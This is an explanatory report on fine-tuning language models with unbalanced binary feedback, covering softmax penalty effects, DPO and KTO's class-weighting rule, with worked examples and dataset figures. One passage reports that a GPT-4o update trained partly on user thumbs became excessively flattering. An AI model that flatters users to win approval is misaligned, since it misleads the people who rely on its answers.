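# Training language models on unequal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs

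## What binary feedback is and how a penalty changes a model

Binary feedback is a good-or-bad label on a single output of a language model. The label can come from a user who clicks thumbs-down under a chatbot's reply, a moderation filter that flags a message, or a program that checks the model's answer to a maths problem against the correct one. Approved outputs are those labelled good, and disapproved outputs are those labelled bad. Several training methods use these labels directly, raising the probability of approved outputs and lowering the probability of disapproved ones. Their main advantage is that they don't need a second output to compare with the first.

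Developers rarely have equal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs. A developer may have seven complaints for every compliment, or many flagged messages and no approved ones. In the arithmetic of a single training step, a penalty is exactly a reward with the sign reversed, but its effect on the model is quite different, and most of the trouble with unequal data comes from that difference.

### Probabilities, fine-tuning and the reference model

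A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (the technical name is a logit). A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score z and divides by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. For example, an output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens and have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs y for each prompt x, and write it π(y|x).

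The simplest way to use approved outputs is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer collects good answers and adjusts the model's parameters to minimize −log π(y|x) on them. This loss reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives the approved answer a probability of 1. The loss doesn't include bad outputs. They become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one, so raising the approved answer's probability lowers the total probability of all other outputs.

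Many of the methods that also use disapproved outputs keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. With it a trainer can compute the log-ratio of an output:

r(x, y) = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The log-ratio is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if it has made the output less likely. If the output's probability has doubled, the log-ratio is about 0.69 nats, the units of natural logarithms. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat the log-ratio as the reward that the model implicitly assigns to an output. They expect it to rise for approved outputs and fall for disapproved ones during training.

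The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree everywhere and grows as they diverge. Because the average weights each output by the policy's probability of producing it, an output that the policy has almost stopped producing adds almost nothing, however far its log-ratio has fallen. The KL divergence therefore mostly reflects the outputs that gained probability.

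Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method before the ones in this report, uses the KL divergence as a leash. The trainer maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the number β sets how tight the leash is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the second term. It stops the policy from wandering into outputs on which the reward estimates are unreliable, and it keeps the policy from settling on one high-reward answer to everything. Any term that holds the model in place like this while other terms push on it is an anchor. A likelihood loss on good text is another common one.

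### Preference pairs and single labels

Most human feedback in research comes as preference pairs. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one, which leaves a preferred output y_w and a dispreferred output y_l. The older procedure first fits a separate reward model to these choices and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a trainer can skip both stages and minimize a single loss, known as DPO after the paper's title:

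L_DPO = −log σ( β r(x, y_w) − β r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred output rises relative to that of the dispreferred one. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even while both outputs become less likely, provided the dispreferred one drops faster.

A gradient step on this loss raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) together, scaled by the coefficient σ(β r(x, y_l) − β r(x, y_w)). This coefficient is close to 1 while the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards 0 once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the coefficient can make the model degenerate. This is an early sign that lowering the probability of outputs without some limit is risky, even when each decrease is paired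 with an increase for another output.

Paired feedback has equal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs, because every disapproved output comes with an approved one for the same prompt. In binary feedback, each output is labelled on its own, so the numbers can differ. In the format described in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, each example consists of a prompt, a completion and a label that is true or false. For instance, one example could have the prompt "The sky is", the completion "blue" and the label true.

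A trainer can turn preference pairs into single labels by splitting each pair into an approved output and a disapproved one. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for most of their experiments with KTO, a loss for binary feedback with a separate weight for each label. They rightly call the assumption behind the split naive, because the output that lost the comparison may still be a good answer. The split also produces equal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs, which is very unlikely with labels from users or filters.

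### Where unequal numbers come from

The largest published count in this report from a deployed system comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 2.76 million of its messages from the first three and a half months. Users approved 51,338 messages and disapproved 55,798. They chose a reason for each disapproval: 26,747 nonsensical, 21,584 off topic, 2,272 inappropriate and 5,195 for other reasons. The ratio of 0.92 approved outputs to every disapproved one looks almost ideal.

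The nearly even split between approvals and disapprovals looks less ideal when compared with the quality of the messages. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample, and by majority vote they rated 83 percent of the bot's messages good, but only 48 percent of users' clicks were approvals. Users clicked on fewer than 4 percent of messages, and those who did clearly weren't giving approvals in proportion to quality.

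The two labels also differ in reliability. Crowdworkers agreed that about 90 percent of the liked BlenderBot messages were good. But among the disliked messages, they also called 53 percent of those marked "nonsensical" and 38 percent of those marked "off topic" good. When each category is weighted by its size, roughly 49 percent of all disliked messages were good, so penalizing every disliked message would mean penalizing an acceptable reply about half the time.

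Even when the totals are nearly equal, one type of disapproved output can be much rarer than approved outputs. If the trainer only wants to make the bot less offensive and counts only outputs labeled "inappropriate" as disapproved, the same collection has about 23 approved outputs for each disapproved one. The balance also changed over time, or at least between samples. In early figures from *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced the system, users liked 4.0 percent of the 175-billion-parameter version's messages and disliked about 3.0 percent.

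Small deployments can produce very little feedback to train on. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a tool for querying population-health data. Its users held 354 chats between June 2025 and February 2026, giving 29 a thumbs-up and 18 a thumbs-down and leaving 307 unrated.

When users rarely click thumbs up or down, model developers look for other signals, which have a different balance of approval and disapproval. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the 372 software developers in the sample used the thumbs on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. The researchers then had a language model classify the sentiment of each follow-up prompt, assuming that an irritated follow-up showed disapproval of the previous reply. The model classified about 7 percent of turns as negative and 1 percent as positive. The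 researchers explain, probably correctly, that users need to correct bad answers but don't need to reply to good ones. The classifier was also better at spotting complaints, matching human judgement on 85 percent of the negative turns and 69 percent of the positive ones.

Some feedback channels record only one label. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta's AI chatbot, which users attach to about 0.1 percent of messages. They counted every message without a heart as the other class, so their "disapproved" outputs are mostly ones that nobody reacted to. The reward model sometimes scored proper refusals low because people seldom send a heart to a refusal. Moderation filters mark only bad outputs, and the absence of a flag doesn't mean that anyone approved of the output.

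When an automatic checker labels a model's outputs, the model's accuracy determines the ratio of approved to disapproved outputs, so the ratio changes during training. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on maths problems with a program that returns +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each batch held 1,024 problems with 8 attempts at each, or 8,192 outputs in all. A model that gets a quarter of its attempts right produces 2,048 approved outputs and 6,144 disapproved ones per batch. Once it gets three quarters right, the numbers swap.

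Companies use these labels to train commercial models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was trained partly with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was so flattering that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names that signal as one of several likely contributors, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

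### What a penalty does under a softmax

Suppose a model has only a handful of possible outputs, each with one score, and the trainer disapproves of output k. The most direct response is to lower log p_k by a small step of gradient descent on the scores. From the softmax formula,

log p_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to the penalized output's own score gives 1 − p_k. Differentiating with respect to the score of any other output j gives −p_j. A step of size η downhill subtracts η times each derivative, so the scores change as follows:

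z_k changes by −η(1 − p_k)

z_j changes by +η p_j, for every other output j

In the second line, the scores of the other outputs rise even though the trainer expressed no opinion on them. Each score rises in proportion to the probability that output already has, so the score of the most likely alternative rises the most.

Suppose a model gives three outputs, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The trainer penalizes A with a step size of η = 1, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice but makes the change easy to see. A's score falls by 0.4, B's rises by 0.3 and C's rises by 0.1. Multiplying the old probabilities by exp(−0.4), exp(0.3) and exp(0.1) gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

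A's probability fell by 0.16, of which B gained 0.14 and C gained 0.02. B was three times as likely as C before the step, so a proportional split would have given B only 0.12 and C 0.04. In general, one step multiplies the ratio p_i/p_j of any two unpenalized outputs by exp(η(p_i − p_j)), so the likelier output's lead always increases in relative terms.

Approval runs the same formulas with the signs reversed. The table compares the one-step penalty with two other treatments of the same starting model.

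| Treatment (η = 1) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One penalty on A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Three penalties on A | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| One approval of C | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

If C is the right answer, a single approved example of it triples its probability. A single penalty on A raises C's probability only from 0.10 to 0.12, and two more penalties bring it slightly below 0.10, because by then B is absorbing nearly all the probability. If B is as wrong as A, training has replaced one error with another and raised B's probability from 0.60 to 0.83. The KL divergence from the starting model grows from 0.06 nats after the first penalty to 0.68 after the third. A KL penalty would have resisted that drift, but it would not have favored C over B.

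An approved output shows the trainer which output should become more likely, but a disapproved output shows only which should become less likely. When a penalty lowers the probability of a disapproved output, the model's existing probabilities determine which other outputs become more likely.

This can work out well. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a word problem whose answer is 7. The model answers 6, the penalty lowers the score of 6, and the scores of the alternatives rise according to their current probabilities, the correct 7 among them. Where a model already gives the right answer a decent share, ruling out wrong ones is a reasonable way to find it. Where the right answer starts out rare, as C does here, penalties alone do little for it. (A penalty on an output that was unlikely to begin with has stranger effects, which a later section covers.)

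The three-output model simplifies training in two ways. A real trainer adjusts parameters that all outputs share, so a penalty on one sentence will also make similar sentences less likely. And a real output is a long string of tokens with a softmax at each position. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, every token of a wrong solution receives the same −1, including those in any correct steps. Approval likewise rewards the clumsy steps of a correct solution, but in that case the whole string is at least known to lead to an acceptable result.

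### Counts, weights and gradient sizes

Writers on this subject use the word "imbalance" for three separate things, and it pays to keep them apart.

Unequal counts are a fact about the data: 100 approved outputs and 1,000 disapproved ones, say.

A class weight is a chosen number that multiplies the loss of every approved example or every disapproved one. Ethayarajh and colleagues write the approved and disapproved weights as λ_D and λ_U. In Hugging Face's library they are desirable_weight and undesirable_weight, and both default to 1. The effective ratio is the approved count times the approved weight, divided by the disapproved count times the disapproved weight. With 100 approved and 1,000 disapproved outputs, an approved weight of 10 and a disapproved weight of 1 give an effective ratio of 1.

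Changing the number of approved and disapproved examples can have the same effect as weighting them. Han and colleagues resampled their data until messages with a heart made up 10 percent of a million training examples, compared with about 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic. Neither method adds information. Giving a hundred approved outputs a weight of 10 doesn't produce any new examples, and a model can memorize the hundred it has.

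Unequal gradient sizes depend on the model's state and change during training. In the derivation above, the push on a labelled output's own score is 1 − p_k. As training succeeds, this push shrinks for an approved output, from 0.4 when its probability is 0.60 to 0.01 when its probability is 0.99, but grows for a disapproved one. In the three penalties on A it was 0.40, then 0.56, then 0.77, and it keeps rising towards 1. The loss on approved text cannot fall below zero, but the loss on disapproved text, log p_k, has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely. A run that starts with equal counts and equal weights can therefore end up with most of the push coming from penalties.

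The preferred and dispreferred outputs in a DPO pair can change a model by different amounts, even though there is one of each and the same coefficient multiplies both. Suppose the preferred output, C, has probability 0.10 and the dispreferred one, A, has probability 0.60. The term for C would change the scores of A, B and C by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, and the term for A would change them by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Measured as vectors, the first change is more than twice as long as the second.

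How the gradient's size changes during training depends on the loss. Zhu and colleagues write their loss in terms of the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every push by an extra factor of p_k, so a penalty shrinks toward zero as the output becomes rare. At a probability of 0.01, the push on the output's own score is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the logarithmic loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove something similar for KTO. Under a mild condition, an example's contribution to the gradient tends to zero as its log-ratio, measured against a reference point, becomes extreme in either direction. They note that this can keep the model from fitting wrong labels, but that it may also prevent the model from learning some examples that are hard and correct. Many of BlenderBot's disliked messages were fine, so wrong labels do occur in practice.

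A class weight is usually fixed for the whole run. It can exactly cancel a tenfold difference in counts, but it can't adjust to a difference in gradient size that grows from small at the first step to large by the thousandth.

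## KTO's weighting rule for unequal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting KTO's two class weights, λ_D and λ_U, so that the weighted count of approved outputs equals or slightly exceeds that of disapproved outputs. This rule takes one line of arithmetic to apply, but there is little published evidence for it. Equal weighted counts also don't guarantee that the two classes influence the model equally, because each example's influence changes during training.

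### The loss, step by step

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and each extra dollar matters less the further they already are from that point. They also feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. This is called loss aversion, and the theory represents it with a multiplier λ on losses. If λ is 2, losing $100 feels twice as bad as winning $100 feels good.

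KTO puts a model's outputs in the place of the dollars. For each labelled output, the trainer first computes the log-ratio r(x, y) and subtracts a reference point z0, which gives

z = r(x, y) − z0

The trainer then multiplies z by a constant β, passes it through the logistic function σ and multiplies by the class weight. The result is the value of the output:

v = λ_D σ(βz) for an approved output

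v = λ_U σ(−βz) for a disapproved output

The loss on an example is its class weight minus its value. The loss on an approved output is therefore λ_D(1 − σ(βz)), which falls towards zero as the output becomes more likely. The loss on a disapproved output is λ_U σ(βz), which falls towards zero as the output becomes less likely. Both losses stay between zero and their class weights, whereas the plain log-probability penalty has no lower bound.

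Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Kahneman and Tversky's curve with the logistic function because the exponent in the original made training numerically unstable. Like the original, the logistic curve is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions. β controls how soon it flattens, and they set it to 0.1 in most experiments.

The reference point z0 is meant to be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so that an approved output counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the policy's average log-ratio. Computing that average exactly would require sampling new outputs from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO approximates it by pairing each prompt in the current batch with an output that belongs to a different prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the result is negative, the trainer uses zero.

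If the mismatched pairs in a batch of four have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.0, their average is 0.4, so z0 is 0.4 for every example in the batch. If the average were −0.5, z0 would be zero.

Besides saving time, the mismatched pairs limit how much the model can reduce the loss by making a reply more likely regardless of the prompt. Suppose the model makes an approved reply more likely by making cheerful replies more likely after every prompt. The reply's log-ratio rises under its own prompt but also under the wrong ones, so z0 rises too and z barely moves. To reduce the loss, the model has to make the reply more likely specifically for the prompt it answers. The trainer treats z0 as a constant when computing gradients, so training never adjusts z0 directly.

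Removing the reference point, z0, lowered performance somewhat. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned for conversation, on the UltraFeedback preference data, once with z0 and once with zero in its place. Without z0, the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 53.5 to 49.5. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 49.0.

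### Equal weighted counts balance the first step only

Differentiating the loss shows how hard each example pushes on the model. The slope of σ(βz) is βσ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), and it is the same for z and −z. Both labels therefore share one formula for the size of the push:

λ × β × σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Gradient descent moves the model along this vector for an approved output, with λ = λ_D, and against it for a disapproved one, with λ = λ_U.

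Before the first training step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio and z0 are zero. Since σ(0) is one half, the factor σ(1 − σ) in each example's gradient is 0.25. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of approved and disapproved outputs, the approved outputs have a total coefficient of λ_D n_D β/4 and the disapproved ones λ_U n_U β/4. The two totals are equal when λ_D n_D = λ_U n_U.

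Even at this point, the rule equalizes only the coefficients. The gradient of log π(y|x) is larger for some outputs than others, as in the earlier three-output example, and no class weight based on counts can correct for this difference.

After the first step the coefficients separate as well. The next table gives the middle factor for β = 0.1.

| Distance of the log-ratio from z0, in nats | σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) | Share of the starting push |
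|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.197 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.105 | 42% |
| 30 | 0.045 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 3% |

A distance of 20 nats is modest for a long reply, although it means that the output's probability has changed by a factor of about 485 million. If each of 200 tokens becomes about 10 percent less likely, the log-ratio of the whole reply falls by roughly 20.

Suppose that midway through training a typical approved output has a log-ratio of 5, a typical disapproved output has −25, and z0 is 2. The approved output is 3 nats above the reference point, so its gradient is scaled by 0.244. The disapproved output is 27 nats below it, so its gradient is scaled by 0.059. If the weighted counts were equal at the start, approved outputs now have about four times the total coefficient of disapproved ones, even though the class weights haven't changed. The imbalance would be reversed if,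 for instance, the model had memorized a few heavily weighted approved outputs while the log-ratios of most disapproved ones had hardly moved from their starting values.

This flattening, or saturation, seems to matter more for the model's performance than exact balance does. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested it on Zephyr by replacing the logistic function with a straight line, so that every example kept its full influence throughout training. BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6 to 6.1 and GSM8K from 53.5 to 42.0, while MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 58.6 to 57.3. These runs split each preference pair into one approved and one disapproved output, so the numbers were equal, but the reasoning scores still fell.

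"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also tests a loss of −log σ, the shape DPO uses. This loss flattens for examples the model already gets right but not for those it gets badly wrong, some of which are mislabeled. A model trained with it scored 43.2 on BIG-Bench Hard and 42.5 on GSM8K. The BIG-Bench Hard score was far above the linear loss's result, but both scores were well below those of KTO's standard loss.

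### The rule and its versions

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the effective ratio

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

falls in a narrow interval that starts at 1. One of the two weights stays at 1 and the trainer changes the other. They found the interval by experiment and do not derive it from the theory.

The interval is 1 to 4/3 in the first version of the paper, from February 2024, and 1 to 3/2 in the current version. A revision that had already moved λ_D and λ_U from a separate function into the value function still has 4/3, so the wider interval came in a later revision than the new form of the loss.

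Hugging Face's documentation follows the older figure and recommends increasing the weight of the less common label until the effective ratio is between 1:1 and 4:3. Its formula also follows the earlier draft in placing the class weight outside the value function, but this doesn't affect training because λ(1 − σ) equals λ − λσ.

Two examples show what the rule asks for.

| Data | Weight left at 1 | Other weight, ratio 1 to 4/3 | Other weight, ratio 1 to 3/2 |
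|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 approved, 10,000 disapproved | λ_U | λ_D from 10 to 13.33 | λ_D from 10 to 15 |
| 9,000 approved, 1,000 disapproved | λ_D | λ_U from 6.75 to 9 | λ_U from 6 to 9 |

When disapproved outputs are the rare ones, the larger λ_U corresponds to the lower end of the interval, because a smaller penalty weight favours the approved outputs. A λ_U of 9 gives an effective ratio of 1, and reducing it to 6.75 raises the ratio to 4/3.

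The worked example in the revision of the KTO paper with the 4/3 limit could mislead a trainer, because it gives a range for λ_D of 10 to 10.33 when there is one approved output for every ten disapproved. The 10.33 is evidently a slip for 13.33, which is four thirds of 10 and the value Ethayarajh and colleagues used in their experiment.

The best ratio also depended on the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 4:3 worked best on unequal samples from three collections of human preferences, whichever label was rarer. The collections were Anthropic's HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness; OpenAssistant, whose conversations volunteers wrote; and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit. A ratio of 1:1 worked best on unequal samples from UltraFeedback, where the feedback came from an AI system. The ends of the original interval are therefore the best settings for two groups of datasets,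 and the best ratio for a new dataset may fall outside that interval.

*Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024) concludes, in the abstract of the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that no single loss of this kind is best in every setting. Likewise, no single ratio should be assumed to be best in every setting.

### Weights change which outputs gain probability

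Class weights change the level of approval at which KTO starts to favour an output, although they look like a correction for the size of each group. This change follows directly from the loss.

Suppose many people label the same output and a share a of them approve. The average loss on that output is

a λ_D (1 − σ(βz)) + (1 − a) λ_U σ(βz)

Training raises the output's probability when a λ_D is greater than (1 − a) λ_U, which means when

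a > λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U)

When both weights are 1, the threshold is one half, so an output gains probability if most people approve of it. With 1,000 approved outputs, 10,000 disapproved ones and λ_D raised to 10, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent. An output that 15 percent of people approve of then gains probability even though 85 percent disapprove.

With 9,000 approved outputs, 1,000 disapproved ones and a λ_U of 9, the threshold is 90 percent, so an answer that 80 percent of people like would lose probability.

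In both cases the threshold equals the overall share of approved labels in the data, as it does whenever the effective ratio is exactly 1. At an effective ratio of 4/3 the threshold is slightly lower, about 7 percent in the first example and 87 percent in the second. The weighting rule therefore makes KTO favour outputs whose approval rate is above the collection's average, whereas without weights it favours outputs that more people like than dislike. Real collections seldom have several labels for one output, but a model treats similar outputs similarly, so roughly the same should apply to groups of similar answers.

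Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a result for the case where approvals and disapprovals have equal weight. If two people hold opposite preferences about the same two outputs, and a trainer splits each preference into one approval and one disapproval, the four labels cancel out and KTO leaves the policy unchanged. With a λ_D of 10, each output's one approval counts ten times as much as its one disapproval, so training makes both outputs more likely.

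Whether the lower threshold is desirable depends on why the numbers are unequal. In data like those from Google's coding assistant, the low share of approvals is partly due to users' habits, so comparing each output with the average makes sense. If careful raters have judged every output and found ten in eleven to be bad, the low share is due to the model. Weighting the labels so that approvals and disapprovals count equally in total then trains the model towards the least bad answers, and may produce more answers of a kind that the raters would reject.

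Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that λ_D and λ_U can also act as importance weights, which correct a collection whose mix of labels differs from the mix the trainer wants. In the BlenderBot data, for example, crowdworkers rated 83 percent of messages good. Weights that brought users' clicks into line with those ratings would produce an effective ratio of 83 to 17, or about 4.9. This is far outside either version of the interval, so the same two weights can't serve both purposes at once.

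### The experiment that discarded approved data

The main evidence that KTO can cope with unequal numbers comes from experiments on Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Ethayarajh and colleagues started with preference data from HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, split into equal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs. They then randomly discarded increasing fractions of the approved outputs and kept all the disapproved ones. Discarding 90 percent left one approved output for every ten disapproved ones and reduced the dataset to 55 percent of its original size. For that run they set λ_U to 1 and λ_D to 13.33, the highest value the original interval allows.

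GPT-4 scored each model by comparing the model's answers with those that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. A model trained with KTO did better than the same model trained with DPO on the complete preference pairs, even after 90 percent of the approved outputs were removed from the KTO data.

This is good evidence that KTO doesn't need a matching approved output for each disapproved one, but much weaker evidence for the weighting rule. Every unequal run that Ethayarajh and colleagues report uses weights that satisfy the rule, and they report no run on the same reduced data with both weights at 1. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the 1:10 model would have done just as well without the weight of 13.33 or would have collapsed. They also report no run on a small balanced collection, with 90 percent of the approved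 and disapproved outputs alike removed, which would have shown whether the model learned anything from the surplus of disapproved outputs.

DPO on Llama-7B was also a fairly weak baseline. KTO on the full data, without prior fine-tuning, already beat DPO alone at that size by a statistically significant margin, so KTO could lose some quality and still outperform DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues had compared earlier methods and found that alignment gave virtually no improvement over supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

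Using GPT-4 as the judge adds some uncertainty. In a separate test on Mistral-7B, human workers compared answers from KTO and DPO models with the fine-tuning targets. Their individual judgements agreed with GPT-4's in 68.7 percent of the KTO comparisons and 65.9 percent of the DPO comparisons. The humans favoured KTO more clearly than GPT-4 did. They preferred KTO's answers to the targets 72.9 percent of the time and DPO's 62.1 percent of the time, while GPT-4's figures were 65.2 and 60.0 percent. The disagreement therefore does not suggest that GPT-4 was biased towards KTO, but small differences in its scores are weak evidence.

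In a related experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the effect of removing pairs separately from the effect of imbalance. They trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one output per prompt, which removed all the original pairs and 72 percent of the training data. The KTO model beat the fine-tuning targets in 63.1 percent of comparisons, close to its 65.2 percent with all the outputs and above DPO's 60.0 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the safest reading is that KTO lost little without the pairs. The experiment does not show how KTO behaves when one label is ten times as common as the other.

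### What happened when the approved weight changed

Ethayarajh and colleagues varied λ_D while holding everything else fixed, though on balanced data. They trained Zephyr on UltraFeedback for one pass, with λ_U at 1 and β at 0.1. Splitting each preference pair gave equal numbers of approved and disapproved outputs, so λ_D is also the effective ratio.

| λ_D | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
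|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 58.5 | 32.8 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 58.1 | 32.1 |

HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, is the only one of the four tests on which the model scores higher at 1.33 than at 1. On BIG-Bench Hard, moving from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score by 7.2 points, to slightly below the 46.3 the model scored before KTO training. These results fit the finding that 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. They also mean that the top of the recommended interval can be a poor choice, even for balanced data like these. The sweep has no run at 1.5, the upper limit in the current version.

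The scores are noisy, and the small differences between them are probably due to chance. Every GSM8K score that Ethayarajh and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.5, which is what a test on 200 problems would produce. If so, the gap between 53.5 and 52.0 is three problems, and chance alone would move a score by about 3.5 points in either direction. The large drops are harder to explain by chance. Halving the approved weight lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 22 points, and doubling it lowered the GSM8K score by more than 10.

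The right effective ratio depends on the loss as well as the dataset. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference model from KTO to save memory, the best setting shifted, even though the data were the same. They report results for this version with λ_D at 1.75, and found that using either 1.5 or 2.0 instead lowered its scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard by several points.

### Loss aversion and the exception for toxicity

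KTO's weights for approved outputs (λ_D) and disapproved outputs (λ_U) both default to 1, and the rule gives approved outputs as much total weight as disapproved ones or up to a third more. Hugging Face's documentation describes KTO, which is named after the psychologists of loss aversion, as weighting the two labels asymmetrically to reflect that aversion. Taken literally, that would mean λ_U larger than λ_D, with penalties counting for more than approvals.

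Part of the explanation is that λ applies to any outcome below the reference point in prospect theory, but to a label in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses match only once training has moved every approved output above the reference point and every disapproved output below it. Before then, an approved output can be below the reference point, where prospect theory would count it as a loss, and still have the weight λ_D. They suggest a larger λ_D for these approved outputs, but leave this for future work.

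Apart from any psychological argument, it seems sensible to give approved outputs more weight because an approval specifies what the model should produce and a penalty does not. No experiment in the paper isolates this explanation, and the result on UltraFeedback, where giving approved outputs a third more weight did not help, is a reason to doubt it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks in which avoiding bad outputs is the priority, such as reducing toxicity. For these tasks, they suggest that giving disapproved outputs the larger total weight may work better. They think it would help most when the approved outputs are themselves a bit toxic, as happens when a trainer splits pairs in which people chose the less offensive of two offensive replies. Giving the approved outputs a large weight would then teach the model a milder form of the behaviour the trainer wants to remove.

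The argument is reasonable, but they report no toxicity experiment that tests it. The nearest evidence is the sweep on Zephyr, where the two settings below 1 gave disapproved outputs the greater weight. At 0.75, the model lost 2 points or less on each test. At 0.5, its BIG-Bench Hard score fell to 30.5 from a starting score of 46.3. None of the tests measured toxicity, so a lower λ_D might have had benefits that the scores did not show. A trainer who relies on the exception should still test the model's general abilities, because the loss could be large.

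### Ten times the weight is not ten times the data

A class weight adds no new examples, and it can't put an approved one into a batch that has none.

In the 1:10 collection, each randomly drawn example has a 10/11 chance of being disapproved, so a batch of size m has no approved output with probability (10/11)^m. This probability is about 5 percent for a batch of 32 and about 47 percent for a batch of 8. With batches of 8, nearly half of all steps would therefore consist only of penalties, whatever the value of λ_D.

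The other steps exceed the effective ratio of 4/3. About 37 percent of batches of 8 have exactly one approved output, and with λ_D at 13.33, that output outweighs the seven disapproved ones by almost two to one. Another 16 percent have two or more, and two approved outputs outweigh six disapproved ones by more than four to one. The 4/3 ratio therefore holds only as an average over many steps, while individual steps either only penalize disapproved outputs or give most of the weight to one or more approved ones.

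The weighted average is less reliable than an equally weighted average of the same number of examples. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 approved outputs with a weight of 10 and 10,000 disapproved outputs with a weight of 1, the result is about 3,600, compared with 11,000 actual examples. This is only a rough guide because the formula assumes that gradients vary about equally from one example to the next.

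Larger batches reduce the swings. Hugging Face recommends an effective batch size (the number of examples behind each update) between 16 and 128. At 16, about 22 percent of random batches from the 1:10 collection would have no approved output, and at 128 almost none would. The order of the data also matters, because the library's standard KTO loss requires the trainer to read examples in sequence to keep the mismatched pairs the same. If every eleventh example in the file were approved, any batch of 11 or more would contain at least one approved output. An unshuffled file with all the approved outputs at the front would produce long runs of batches with a single label.

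Small batches can also give KTO a poor estimate of its reference point, z0. An update can combine several smaller batches, but KTO estimates z0 separately within each one. Hugging Face advises at least 4 examples in each, and warns that the estimate will be poor with fewer, even if the update as a whole is large.

Unequal data probably also distort the estimate of the reference point, z0. In a 1:10 collection, most mismatched pairs consist of a disapproved output attached to the wrong prompt. Training makes those outputs less likely, and it tends to do so under other prompts too because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. The average log-ratio of the pairs would then be negative, and KTO would set z0 to zero. The reference point would no longer reflect how far the policy has moved, even while heavily weighted approved examples could be moving it far.

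### Training with only one label

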